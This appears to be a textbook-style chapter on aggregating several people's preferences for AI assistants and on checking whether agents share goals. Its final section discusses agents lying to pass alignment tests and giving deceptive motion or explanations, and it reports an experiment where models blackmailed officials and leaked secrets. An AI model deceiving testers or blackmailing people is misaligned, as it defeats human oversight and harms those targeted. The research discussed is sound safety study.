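Fickinger and colleagues' first paper describes a test of the method on a 5 × 6 grid with three features and 40 steps. The strategic person valued the first two features at 0.9 and 1 and did not care about the third. When the other person cared only about the first feature, the strategic person did best by taking their own favourite route. When the other person cared only about the third, the strategic person did better with a different route that skewed the rewards the assistant inferred. The computer found these routes very quickly, so the difficulty of the calculation does not protect such an assistant. Users may still lack the information to do the calculation, because it requires a good guess about what the others will demonstrate.

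### Gibbard's theorem

Replacing the average with another rule would not remove the problem in general. Gibbard called a procedure straightforward if everyone has a strategy that is best for them whatever the others do. In 1973 he proved that when a procedure involves no chance, has at least three possible outcomes and allows people to have any preferences, it is straightforward only if one person dictates the outcome. In 1978 he extended the result to procedures that use chance, showing that every straightforward one is a lottery over procedures that each either allow only two outcomes or let one person choose from a menu.

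The theorem applies even without ballots. Fickinger and colleagues treat each person's whole demonstration as their move in the procedure and the assistant's behaviour as the outcome, so the theorem covers any method of learning from several people's demonstrations, however sophisticated its inference.

This shows that someone will sometimes have a reason to mislead the assistant, but not how often or how much harm it does. The theorem also assumes that people care only about the outcome and are not affected by the demonstration itself.

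### Demonstrations with consequences

Fickinger and colleagues' remedy is to drop that last assumption. Suppose Ben has to eat the bowl of curry that he cooks to show the assistant what he likes. If r is how hot he makes it, he minimises

β(r − 6)² + (r/2 − 6)²

The first term is his dislike of his own bowl, and the second is his dislike of the shared pot. The weight β is how much the demonstration matters to him compared with what the assistant does later. Earlier sections used β for the rationality coefficient, which is unrelated. The best choice is r = 6 + 6/(4β + 1), up to the limit of 10.

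| β | Ben's own bowl | Shared pot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 1 | 7.2 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 6.3 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 6.01 | 3.01 |

If Ben can add any amount, he never becomes completely honest, because a very small exaggeration hardly spoils his bowl. If he can only add whole spoonfuls, he is completely honest once β is above 2.75. Going from 6 to 7 would add β to the first term and reduce the second by only 2.75, from 9 to 6.25, so he stays at 6.

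The paper's general bound follows the same reasoning. If all rewards are whole numbers no greater than M, honesty is everyone's best strategy when β > M, because a person who lies loses at least 1 point, multiplied by β, and gains at most M. For other rewards, the threshold is M divided by the smallest gap between a person's best reward and a lower one. This reasoning applies to a single choice. If M limits the reward for one step and the assistant then acts for many steps, a person who lies could gain up to M at each step, so a cautious designer should multiply the threshold by the number of steps.

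Fickinger and colleagues call a game collegial if people earn a large enough share of the reward through their own actions. This condition can be demanding, since with rewards of up to 10 and a smallest gap of 0.1, β has to exceed 100. In the grid world, the strategic person also became honest only when β was above about 100, and total welfare then rose significantly. The remedy is therefore strongest when the assistant's later decisions matter least. If Ben cooks once and the assistant then cooks for a hundred evenings, β is closer to 0.01.

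Smaller values of β still reduce the incentive to lie. Suppose three people vote on three options, ties are broken at random, and each person's values for the options add up to one. If the other two voters split between your second and third choices, an honest vote produces a three-way tie, worth 1/3 to you on average, while a vote for your second choice makes it win. If your values are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, you gain by lying, since 0.4 is more than 1/3. If you also receive the option you vote for, with β = 1, you get 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 by voting honestly and 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 by lying. Someone with values of 0.45, 0.42 and 0.13 would still lie. Over all possible values, the share of people who could gain by lying falls from 1/3 to 1/9.

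Fickinger and colleagues give the real example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and that learned from users' messages. Within a day, pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks. Fickinger and colleagues argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where such messages have consequences for the sender. Those consequences would probably have prevented the pranks, but they can also bias what a chatbot learns, because people at work write what they want their employer to read.

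### Taking turns at the controls

Demonstrations also matter more if people act many times before the assistant takes over. The first paper models this as a bandit, a repeated choice among M options. At each step, the assistant either picks an option or hands control to one of the people. The assistant sees which option that person picks but not how much they value it.

Suppose everyone gets T turns. The assistant then counts each person's most frequent pick as their vote and chooses the winning option once. Someone who values their favourite at 0.5 and everything else at 0.4 or less has to give up at least 0.1 on half of their turns to change their vote, and can gain at most 0.5. If T is above 10, they would lose more than they could gain by changing it.

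But honest votes reveal only people's favourites. If Ana values three dinners at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and Ben values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6, the second dinner has the highest total but neither would vote for it. An assistant helping one perfectly rational person can copy that person's favourite and have no regret, but when it helps several people, its regret can keep growing in proportion to the length of the game.

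Fickinger and colleagues therefore propose a mechanism that draws out each person's whole ranking.

1. In each round, every person takes a turn and picks an option.
2. If the person has not picked it before, the assistant carries it out and adds 1/t to its score, where t is the number of the round. A repeated pick earns nothing.
3. After each round, the assistant may stop and choose an option at random. The probability is set so that this happens half the time over M rounds.
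4. If it completes all M rounds, it chooses an option with probability proportional to its score.

People prefer rewards now to rewards later, and any round might be the last, so they have a reason to start with their favourite and work down. In the worst case, the best possible total is on the order of √(M log M) times the mechanism's average, where M is the number of options. With 100 options, this factor is about 21, ignoring constants, compared with 100 for choosing at random.

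The guarantee requires a lot of randomness. If everyone values the same dinner at 1 and the other two at 0, the assistant still serves that dinner only 44 per cent of the time. In the example with Ana and Ben, it serves the middle dinner 30 per cent of the time, slightly less often than a uniformly random choice would.

The algorithm as written also lets Ana repeat her favourite in the last round instead of picking Ben's, which is worth nothing to her. This lowers the chance of Ben's favourite in the final draw from 36 to 30 per cent. A designer can close this loophole by offering people only the options they have not yet picked.

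### Payments, restricted preferences and medians

Economists often deal with misreporting by charging people for their influence. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, each person pays an amount equal to the loss their report causes everyone else. In the previous section, Chloe got pizza instead of curry by overstating her dislike of curry. That left Ana and Ben worse off by a total of 4, so Chloe would have to pay 4 for something worth 2 to her. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes versions of this for training language models, as well as older schemes that pay for honest opinions when nobody can check the answers. But *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) points out that settling a payment for every answer is expensive. The same charge also deters a rich person less than a poor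 one.

Gibbard's theorem does not apply if the designer can rule out some preferences. Suppose everyone has one favourite level of heat and likes the curry less the further it is from that level. Economists call such preferences single-peaked, and if the group uses the median, no one with such preferences can gain by misreporting. If Ana wants 0, Ben wants 6 and Chloe joins them wanting 4, the median is 4. It stays at 4 if Ben says 10, and he can move it only by saying less than 4, which makes the curry even milder than he wants. Under averaging, saying 10 would raise the result from 3.3 to 4.7, closer to his favourite.

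Taking the median can reward a false report if someone's preferences have two peaks. Suppose the others want 0 and 5, and Ben likes his curry best at 10, also likes it at 0, and hates anything in between. If he honestly reports 10, the median is 5. If he reports 0, the median is 0, which he prefers. Fickinger and colleagues reject the restriction to single-peaked preferences because rewards in real tasks often have several peaks.

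The median also doesn't depend on how far people are from the result. If three people want 0, 0 and 9, the median is 0 and the average is 3. The squared distances between the result and what each person wants add up to 81 for the median and 54 for the average.

Hao and Duan study reports that can be checked later. Drivers tell a navigation service how likely they think a traffic jam is, and road sensors eventually show whether there was one. Some people exaggerate to gain influence, as when weather forecasters overstate the chance of rain. Using the median report keeps drivers truthful, but total regret grows in proportion to time because the median never gives the most accurate driver full weight. Hao and Duan adjust each driver's weight according to accuracy, which keeps reports truthful and limits total regret to the order of √T over T rounds.

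Suppose a driver believes the chance of a jam is 0.7, and the service lowers a driver's weight in proportion to the squared error of the report. An honest report of 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.21, while a report of 1 has an expected penalty of 0.30, so the driver does better by being honest. This approach suits questions of fact but not preferences, because no sensor can check how hot Ben wants his curry.

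### Strategic raters

Chatbot raters can have similar opportunities to gain by misreporting their preferences. Ordinary training on pooled comparisons ranks answers by their Borda count, so curry wins in the flatmates' example from the previous section. Chloe likes soup best, then pizza, then curry. If she claims to prefer pizza to soup, pizza's average win rate rises from a half to two thirds, which ties it with curry.

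*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) recommends rules that are harder to manipulate than this, such as those that always pick the option that beats every other in a majority vote, if there is one. Developers sometimes use such a rule without intending to. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers replace the raters' individual choices on each pair with the majority's choice before training, which ranks responses by how many others they beat. Chloe's lie then has no effect, because curry still beats both alternatives, but Gibbard's theorem implies that other lies will work in other cases.

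*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) looks for strategyproof training methods, under which no rater can gain by misreporting. It shows that existing methods for diverse raters are not strategyproof. Suppose one rater cares only about brevity and another only about detail. Answer A scores 0.5 on both, while answer B scores 0.75 for brevity and 0 for detail. If both raters are honest, A wins with a total of 1 to B's 0.75. If the first rater pretends to dislike detail as much as they like brevity, A's total falls to 0.5 and B wins. That rater's reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75, but the true total falls from 1 to 0.75.

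A single rater can lie and destroy nearly all of the group's reward for a tiny gain. If one answer is very slightly better for this rater and worthless to everyone else, the rater can get it chosen by claiming to care intensely about a feature that only that answer has and that nobody values.

Removing every incentive to misreport can also lead to much worse choices. Suppose ten raters each have a different favourite answer, worth 1 to them and nothing to the others, and all share a second choice worth 0.99 to each. The shared choice is worth 9.9 in total, but if one rater dictated the choice, the chosen answer would be worth only 1. Kleine Buening and colleagues use Gibbard's results to prove that, with k raters, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total in the worst case, however much data it has.

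Their own method leaves raters a small incentive to lie. It estimates how much each rater values each feature, takes the median for each feature, and chooses the behaviour with the best guaranteed score given the uncertainty in the estimates. It assumes the system can adjust every feature independently, for example by adding detail without losing brevity. Only the sign of each median then matters, so the method in effect takes a majority vote on each feature, and raters gain nothing by exaggerating. Errors in the estimates can still let a rater gain by lying, but the limit on that gain halves whenever the number of comparisons per rater quadruples.

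Kleine Buening and colleagues also conclude that the method approaches the best possible behaviour as raters and comparisons increase. This requires the median preference to be close to the average. In the earlier Pell Grant example, the information has an average value of 1.2, but the median is −1 because most students would rather not read it, and adding raters would not reduce that difference.

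*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* analyses a simpler strategyproof method, in which the system answers each question as a randomly chosen rater would. Developers can build this lottery into a single model. Nobody can gain by exaggerating, because the system uses only which answer a person prefers. In the worst case, the method loses almost all of the best possible improvement over tossing a coin. The paper also measured this loss on four sets of real choices, and the table shows the results.

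| Choices about | Share lost |
|---|---|
| Which patient should receive a kidney | 15.7% |
| Which chatbot answer is better | 26.0% |
| Where to send donated food | 31.0% |
| Whom to save in trolley problems | 41.8% |

The worst case arises when a few people strongly prefer one option and a large majority weakly prefers the opposite. None of these four sets of choices had that pattern, so the losses were far smaller. On the chatbot data, which came from 2,387 people, the method still achieved 74 per cent of the best result.

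The same paper finds that ordinary training on pooled ratings is equivalent to this lottery if raters never make mistakes, each rater contributes the same share of the ratings on every question, and users ask the same kinds of questions as appear in training. That result applies to a chatbot that gives each answer about as often as raters preferred it, but not to one that a developer then trains to give the highest-scoring answer every time.

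### Signs of manipulation in the data

Exaggerated reports and strong opinions both cluster at the ends of the scale, but an experiment can separate them. The designer tells a random half of the users that the assistant will average their reports, and the other half that it will use the median. If their preferences are single-peaked, honest people will answer the same way in both groups. If the reports are more extreme under averaging, some people are exaggerating.

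The designer can also show a random half of the users what the others have reported. If Ben is strategic, he raises his report when he sees that Ana reported 0. If he is honest, he leaves it unchanged, and if he is a conformist, he lowers it. This test helps distinguish manipulation from teaching, because someone who exaggerates only to make a preference clear has no reason to exaggerate more or less depending on what Ana wants.

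Voting records can reveal cruder attempts at manipulation. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026), a paper on public rankings of language models, suggests looking for voters whose votes always help the same model. If an honest vote were equally likely to help or harm a given model, the chance of twenty helpful votes in a row would be about one in a million. The site needs to verify its users to make this check, and it should stop them from skipping comparisons until their chosen model appears. The check can still miss a group that divides the manipulated votes among its members, or a voter who manipulates only some votes. It also misses people who vote honestly but choose questions that suit one model.

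*Users as Annotators* (2025) describes another check, in which users compare answers from two models, one of which is known to be better. A user who often prefers the weaker model's answers is probably a poor source of ratings. A strategic user could pass by being honest when the difference in quality is obvious and lying otherwise.

Raters often give strange ratings without meaning to mislead. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many raters have no settled opinion and make one up when asked. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from their data, the majority judgment of harmfulness changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Before excluding suspected manipulators, a designer should therefore check how many decisions would change, and have people review those decisions.

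## Finding where two agents disagree

People who review a disputed decision need to know what the dispute is about. Two agents, whether people or assistants, may differ in what they intend to do, what they expect to happen, or what they ultimately want. They can agree on one of these and still disagree on the others.

### Actions, outcomes and goals

Suppose an operation either cures a patient, which is worth 100, or harms them, which is worth 0. Three doctors have to choose between operating and waiting.

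| Doctor | Chance of a cure | Value of operating | Value of waiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amin | 0.6 | 60 | 40 | Operate |
| Bell | 0.3 | 30 | 40 | Wait |
| Cole | 0.6 | 60 | 70 | Wait |

Amin shares Bell's goals and Cole's prediction, but disagrees with both about what to do. Bell and Cole both wait, though for different reasons. We can tell them apart by asking how likely they think a cure is, but not by asking what they intend to do. If a trial then shows that the chance of a cure is 0.65, Bell will operate and Cole will still wait.

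Differences in predictions and goals can also cancel out. A doctor who put the chance at 0.8 and valued waiting at 70 would operate, just like Amin. If everyone picks the option with the highest expected value and there are no ties, only agreement on both predictions and goals ensures agreement on the action.

This suggests an order for the questions.

1. Ask what each agent would do. If the answers match, the agents can act, but they should continue if the decision will come up again or if pooling their evidence might change both their minds.
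2. Ask how likely each agent thinks each outcome is. If the answers differ, have them share their evidence and then ask about actions again.
3. Ask what each agent would do at a stated probability, for example "At what chance of a cure would you start to operate?" Amin and Bell would say 0.4, and Cole would say 0.7.

The third question reveals a difference in goals even if the doctors still disagree about the patient, and nobody has to put a number on the value of waiting. Questions about predictions come before questions about goals because evidence can often settle disagreements about predictions. A difference in goals may remain after everyone has seen the same evidence, and the group then needs a rule for combining what its members want. Each question is worth asking only if the answer could change a decision.

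### Showing what one is about to do

A robot can make its intended action clear through the way it moves. If a person and a robot are clearing a table with two objects left on it, the person can take one object once they can tell that the robot is reaching for the other. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes predictable motion, which is what an observer who knows the goal would expect, from legible motion, which lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it quickly. Reaching straight for the object on the right is predictable. Swinging out further to the right is more legible, because nobody would take that path to the object on the left.

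Their model of the observer is the Boltzmann model with the roles reversed, so that the person now infers the robot's goal:

P(goal | path so far) is proportional to P(goal) × exp(−extra cost)

The extra effort is how much more effort this path takes to reach the goal than the best one. Suppose the robot is partway along the direct path to the object on the right. Finishing there takes no extra effort, while switching to the other object would take an extra effort of 1. An observer who started at even odds now gives the object on the right a probability of 0.73. If the robot swings out instead, so that the extra effort is 1 for the object on the right and 4 for the other, the probability rises to 0.95.

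A path's legibility score is the average of this probability along the path, with more weight on the early part. The planner starts with the most predictable path and gradually bends it to raise the score. Dragan and Srinivasa found that the planner sometimes never stops bending the path, because the inference depends only on the difference between the two extra costs. With extra costs of 21 and 30, the model gives the correct goal a probability above 0.999, although a real observer would probably think the robot was broken. They therefore capped the path's total cost.

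They tested seven caps online, with 297 usable responses. Each participant watched a video of a dot moving towards one of two goals and stopped the video when they felt sure which goal it was heading for. Legibility rose until the cap reached 40 and then levelled off. It was expected to fall at higher caps, but did not fall significantly. With the loosest cap, 320, people either guessed almost at once or waited until the end. In a follow-up with 90 people, who saw only the first half of each path, confidence and accuracy were highest at 40. At 320, people were significantly more likely to think the robot was heading for neither goal, a possibility the robot's model of them does not include.

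Exaggeration also cannot help when the robot wants the middle one of three objects, since leaning either way suggests one of the others.

### Explaining a plan

Sometimes a person can see what a robot plans to do but not why. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) traces this to a difference between the robot's model of the task and the person's. It defines a complete explanation as a set of corrections to the person's model that makes the robot's plan the best one in that model too. The textbook *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) uses the same definition.

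In one example, a robot has to carry a block to another place. It picks up the block, tucks in its arm, moves, and puts the block down. The person doesn't know that the robot can topple over if it moves with its arm out, so tucking looks like a wasted step. A single correction, that the robot must tuck its arm before moving, is enough to explain the step.

That explanation can stop working if the person later learns that the robot also has to crouch before it moves. They don't know that tucking the arm also makes the robot crouch, so they expect a separate crouching step, and the plan looks wrong again. A more robust explanation would have included both facts from the start. The plan would then still make sense whatever else they learned about the robot's model.

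The program finds the shortest explanation by starting from the person's model and adding one correction, then two, and so on, until the robot's plan is the best one. It finds the shortest robust explanation by starting from the robot's model and looking for the largest set of differences it can safely leave unexplained. In two of the three test domains, the models differed in ten ways. The shortest explanations needed one to three corrections, and the robust ones needed one to five. In the third domain, where the models differed in five ways, nearly all the differences mattered. The search can be slow. For one problem about stacking blocks, it took 18 seconds with three differences and nearly two hours with ten.

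The method assumes that the robot knows the person's model and that the person can plan as well as the robot does. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018), a later study with human participants, relates the method to everyday explanations, which compare a choice with its alternatives and leave out whatever doesn't affect the comparison.

An explanation that leaves things out can hide a disagreement. Suppose a fourth doctor puts the chance of a cure at 0.3 and also values waiting at 70. Either fact is enough to explain to Amin why this doctor waits, so the shortest explanation includes only one of them. Hearing only about the 0.3 would lead Amin to wrongly expect the doctor to operate once the chance rises to 0.6. A robust explanation can also omit the other fact, because learning it would never make waiting look like a mistake. Anyone who wants to find every disagreement therefore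 has to ask about goals as well, even after a satisfactory explanation.

### Agreeing about what will happen

Amin and Bell have the same goals, so they may be able to settle their dispute by talking. In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved that two honest Bayesian agents who started with the same prior must have equal probabilities if each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

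Suppose both doctors initially gave a cure a 50 per cent chance, and each has since seen the result of a different private test that is right 80 per cent of the time. Bell's result was bad, so Bell says 0.2. Amin's result was good, so Amin would have said 0.8, but says 0.5 after hearing Bell's estimate. Bell can now tell that Amin's result was good and also moves to 0.5. The theorem does not imply that people should average their estimates. If both results had been good, both doctors would have started at 0.8 and ended at 0.94.

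*The Complexity of Agreement* (Aaronson, 2005) shows that about 1/(δε²) messages are enough for two agents in such a conversation to come within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. If ε and δ are both 0.1, that is about 1,000 messages, ignoring constants. The number does not depend on how much the agents know, and each message can be as short as two bits.

The limit exists because accuracy improves as long as the agents disagree. Suppose one agent makes a prediction and the other, after taking it into account, makes a different one. If the two predictions differ by more than ε in more than a share δ of cases, the second has an average squared error at least δε² lower. The error is always between 0 and 1, so this can happen at most 1/(δε²) times.

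Human conversations rarely go this way. In Aaronson's example, Bob says there is a 5 per cent chance of useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice replies 90 per cent. If the theorem's assumptions hold, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90 per cent on average. If Bob moves only to 10 per cent, as most people might, then the two probably started with different priors, do not trust each other, or are not reasoning as the theorem requires.

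Exact Bayesian reasoning is also too demanding for real agents. Aaronson gives a method that lets agents with limited computing power imitate it, but its running time is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶). Even if ε and δ are both one half, that exponent is 512 before constant factors.

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces the shared prior and exact reasoning with a condition that can be checked against records. In its example, a doctor and a predictive model discuss patients one at a time and learn each outcome. The model is conversation-calibrated if its predictions are right on average among the cases where it gave the same prediction and the doctor had given the same one immediately before. For example, among the patients for whom the doctor put the chance of recovery at 0.3 and the model replied 0.5, half should recover. The doctor has to meet the same condition.

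If both do, their predictions come within ε of each other after at most 1/(δε²) rounds on all but a fraction δ of days, and the final predictions are on average more accurate than either's first ones. This is the same limit as Aaronson's, but it requires much weaker assumptions. An efficient algorithm can turn any predictive model into such a partner. It starts from the model's prediction and uses the record of past conversations to correct its later replies. The guarantee needs a long record, so it doesn't apply to a single unusual patient unless the two are Bayesians with a shared and correct prior. The method also works for a larger group, as long as one member and each of the others are calibrated with each other.

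People may find it easier to exchange recommendations than probabilities. Collina and colleagues show that this lowers the limit to 1/(δε) rounds, or 100 if δ and ε are both 0.1. The two sides agree when each considers the other's recommendation at most ε worse than its own, on a scale from 0 to 1.

This faster version requires both sides to judge actions by the same known utility function. Amin and Bell meet that condition, but Amin and Cole do not. If Cole says "wait", Amin may infer that Cole puts the chance of a cure below 0.4, when Cole puts it at 0.6. If they exchange probabilities instead, they will see at once that they agree about the patient but disagree about goals.

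Agents can also agree without learning all they could from each other. Suppose two people each see one of two flipped coins, and the question is whether the coins match. Each gives a probability of 0.5 whatever they see, so they agree immediately, although together they know the answer. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) studies agents that tell each other which action they expect to be best. It finds that the reward from reaching agreement this way decays exponentially with the amount of communication the problem requires.

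### Testing goals with a few questions

Once a person has dealt with differences in predictions, they may want to check whether an assistant shares their goals. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) look for a short test that could check this for any agent. An agent is aligned with a person if every policy that is optimal under the agent's reward function is also optimal under the person's.

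The two reward functions do not have to be equal. But it is not enough for the person's best policy to be optimal under the agent's reward function, because an agent whose reward is zero everywhere would then count as aligned.

Brown and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features. For every state, they compare each action a that is best for the person with each action b that is worse, and require the agent's weights w′ to satisfy

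w′ · [expected feature totals after a − expected feature totals after b] > 0

Many of these conditions follow from others. Linear programming removes the redundant ones, and the rest form the test. In one example, an agent crosses an island where reaching the goal earns 50, each step on land loses 1 and each step into water loses 50. The tester needs to ask only two questions: whether the agent would rather go to the goal or cover more land first, and whether it would rather walk on land or in water.

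The same method works for the operation. To check an assistant's choices for every chance of a cure from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, Amin only has to ask what it would do at 0.3 and 0.5. If it prefers to wait at 0.3 and operate at 0.5, it must value a cure above harm, so it will also wait at every lower chance and operate at every higher one. At 0.4 Amin is indifferent, so either choice is fine. An assistant with Cole's goals fails at 0.5. An assistant with Bell's beliefs and goals passes because Amin tells it the chance of a cure in each question, though it would not operate on the actual patient.

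Passing the test shows only that an assistant agrees with Amin on the decisions the test was built for. An assistant that values waiting at 45 would also pass, but it would disagree with Amin if the chance of a cure were 0.42.

The proof assumes that the agent always chooses what is best under its own reward function and that the agent and the tester use the same features. The tester can ask about the weights, the rewards of enough different states, the values of actions, or preferences between two courses of action. Observing the agent's actions is not enough for certainty, because an agent that values two actions equally may take the right one during the test and the wrong one later.

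In randomly generated grid worlds, tests based on weights or preferences were 100 per cent accurate. Brown and colleagues also tried a driving simulation in which the human had no written reward function. They had a simulated human compare pairs of manoeuvres and built a test from the answers. The best tests were also 100 per cent accurate, and one of them needed only six of the 100 original comparisons. In a pilot study with comparisons from real people, the test was 72 per cent accurate. If a fifth of agents are misaligned and the test is equally accurate for aligned and misaligned agents, about 9 per cent of those that pass will still be misaligned, which is too many for a pass to certify that an agent is aligned.

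If the tester could build any environment and see the agent's whole policy in it, two environments would be enough to check approximate alignment in every environment with the same states and reward function. Learning the agent's reward function would take more environments, and the number would grow with the precision required. As with the Maze-Maker game, though, few testers have that much control.

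The assumption that both agents use the same features is the most likely to fail. If an assistant also values the fee the hospital earns from operating, and no question mentions the fee, it can pass the test and still recommend unnecessary operations. Brown and colleagues reply that robots can now sometimes detect when their features do not explain what a person does, as Bobu and colleagues' robot arm did. That helps when the robot lacks a feature the person cares about, but not when the person's test omits something the assistant cares about, such as the fee.

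### Many agents and many objectives

Checking becomes harder as the number of people and objectives grows. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) considers N agents, people and AI systems, that have to agree on M objectives, such as helpfulness, honesty and privacy. For each objective, any two agents' expected scores must be within ε of each other with probability above 1 − δ. Unlike Aumann's theorem and the CIRL game, the analysis does not assume a shared prior.

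Nayebi proves that some cases require at least on the order of

M × N² × log(1/ε)

bits of communication, whatever method the agents use and however much computing power they have. This limits how many objectives a group can be sure of checking. Suppose the group can exchange 10,000 bits and wants to agree to within 0.01. If the constant in the formula is 1 and the logarithm is to base 2, the limits are as follows.

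| Agents | Most objectives the group can be sure of checking |
|---|---|
| 2 | 376 |
| 5 | 60 |
| 10 | 15 |
| 20 | 3 |

Doubling the number of agents quadruples the communication needed, while doubling the number of objectives only doubles it. These limits apply to the hardest cases, and a group whose members already mostly agree may need much less.

Nayebi also gives a method that always succeeds. For each objective, the agents exchange messages until they have a common prior, then continue as in Aaronson's protocol. If D is the number of possible states, the method needs at most on the order of

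M × N² × D + M³ × N⁷ ÷ (ε²δ²)

messages. With ten objectives, five agents, 1,000 states, and ε and δ both 0.1, this is about 780 billion, ignoring constants. The formula therefore shows that agreement is possible in principle, but it is no guide to how long a practical method would take. Reducing the list to two objectives would make the larger term 125 times smaller.

Disagreements about rare situations are also hard to find. Agents that have limited computing power and learn about each other by sampling may need about 1/ν samples to notice that their priors differ by ν. For a difference of one in a million, they would need about a million samples, and the difference might be in the situations where a mistake does the most harm. Nayebi concludes that nobody can encode "all human values", and that designers should agree on a small set of objectives and concentrate their checks on the situations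 that matter most for safety.

The advice is sensible, but the lower bound only partly supports a very short list. The bound grows in proportion to the number of objectives, so twenty objectives take about twice as much communication as ten. The amount of communication becomes unmanageable only if the list is enormous or many agents have to agree.

Nayebi's condition is also closer to agreement about outcomes than about goals. Agents can expect the same score on every objective and still weigh the objectives differently, as the doctors Amin and Cole do. To compare their goals, a tester would have to make the overall value of a plan one of the objectives, or ask about trade-offs as Brown and colleagues do.

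### When an agent's answers are unreliable

All these methods except legible motion and explanation rely on the agents' own answers. An agent may lie to pass a test, just as people may misreport their wishes to sway a group decision, and Nayebi notes that strategic misreporting can only make agreement harder. Motion and explanations can mislead too. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that their method could also produce deliberately deceptive motion, and Chakraborti and colleagues point out that a robot could explain its plan with corrections it knows are false.

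Later events can expose lies about outcomes but not lies about goals. An agent that recognises a six-question test can give the answers the tester wants. The tester can instead watch how it behaves in randomly chosen situations that look like ordinary work, but this takes many more trials. An agent that misbehaves in 2 per cent of situations has a two-in-three chance of getting through 20 without misbehaving. The tester needs about 150 situations to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it misbehave at least once.

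An agent may also answer honestly but be wrong about itself. Brown and colleagues assume that a rational agent can answer any question about its values or policy, but language models do not always behave as their answers suggest. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which models from several developers worked in a simulated company with access to email and sensitive information. Some models from every developer blackmailed officials or leaked secrets to competitors, although they had scored well on ordinary safety tests.

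People's stated preferences tend to reflect ideals and what others approve of, and *Alignment Revisited* (2025) predicts the same of models trained on human writing. It compares the principles that models state in general terms with their choices in detailed scenarios. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) criticises most studies for letting models choose without consequences. In its study, 20 models from ten providers had to carry out the tasks they chose. All 20 had similar preferences, favouring requests to explain a concept or solve a technical problem.

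Part of the gap between the preferences models state and the choices they make may come from how researchers ask. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) let models say that they were neutral or preferred not to answer. When models had these options only while stating their preferences, the preferences they did state matched their forced choices much better. When they could also decline to choose, they did so often enough that the correlation fell to around zero or below. This suggests that many forced choices do not reflect a settled preference. Reminding models of their stated preferences did not reliably make their choices match.

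*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) examines whether models can describe their own behaviour after training on a narrow set of bad examples has made them broadly harmful. In one indirect test, the researchers tell the model that harmless agents always answer in French and harmful ones in German, then record which language it uses. They swap the languages in some runs. The models' descriptions of themselves reflected their misalignment and changed again after further training had corrected it.

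*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) gives models a harder task. They must predict which of two situations would make them more likely to take a certain action, and their own result on a specific test item. These predictions are then compared with what the models do. The paper finds that what language models say about themselves is generic. A generic description fits one model about as well as another, so it is little help in finding where two models differ. The two papers are compatible if models can report a large change in their behaviour but not its finer details.

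A tester should compare an agent's stated goals with its choices and record its predictions separately. Suppose an assistant says it would operate whenever the chance of a cure is above 0.4. The tester gives it cases that look like ordinary work, in which the records support a chance of 0.5, and notes its choice and its estimate of the chance. If it estimates 0.5 and waits, it has misstated its goals. If it estimates 0.3 and waits, its choice fits its stated goals and the error is in its prediction. If it operates in about half of a set of identical cases while giving the same estimate each time, it probably has no settled threshold to report.
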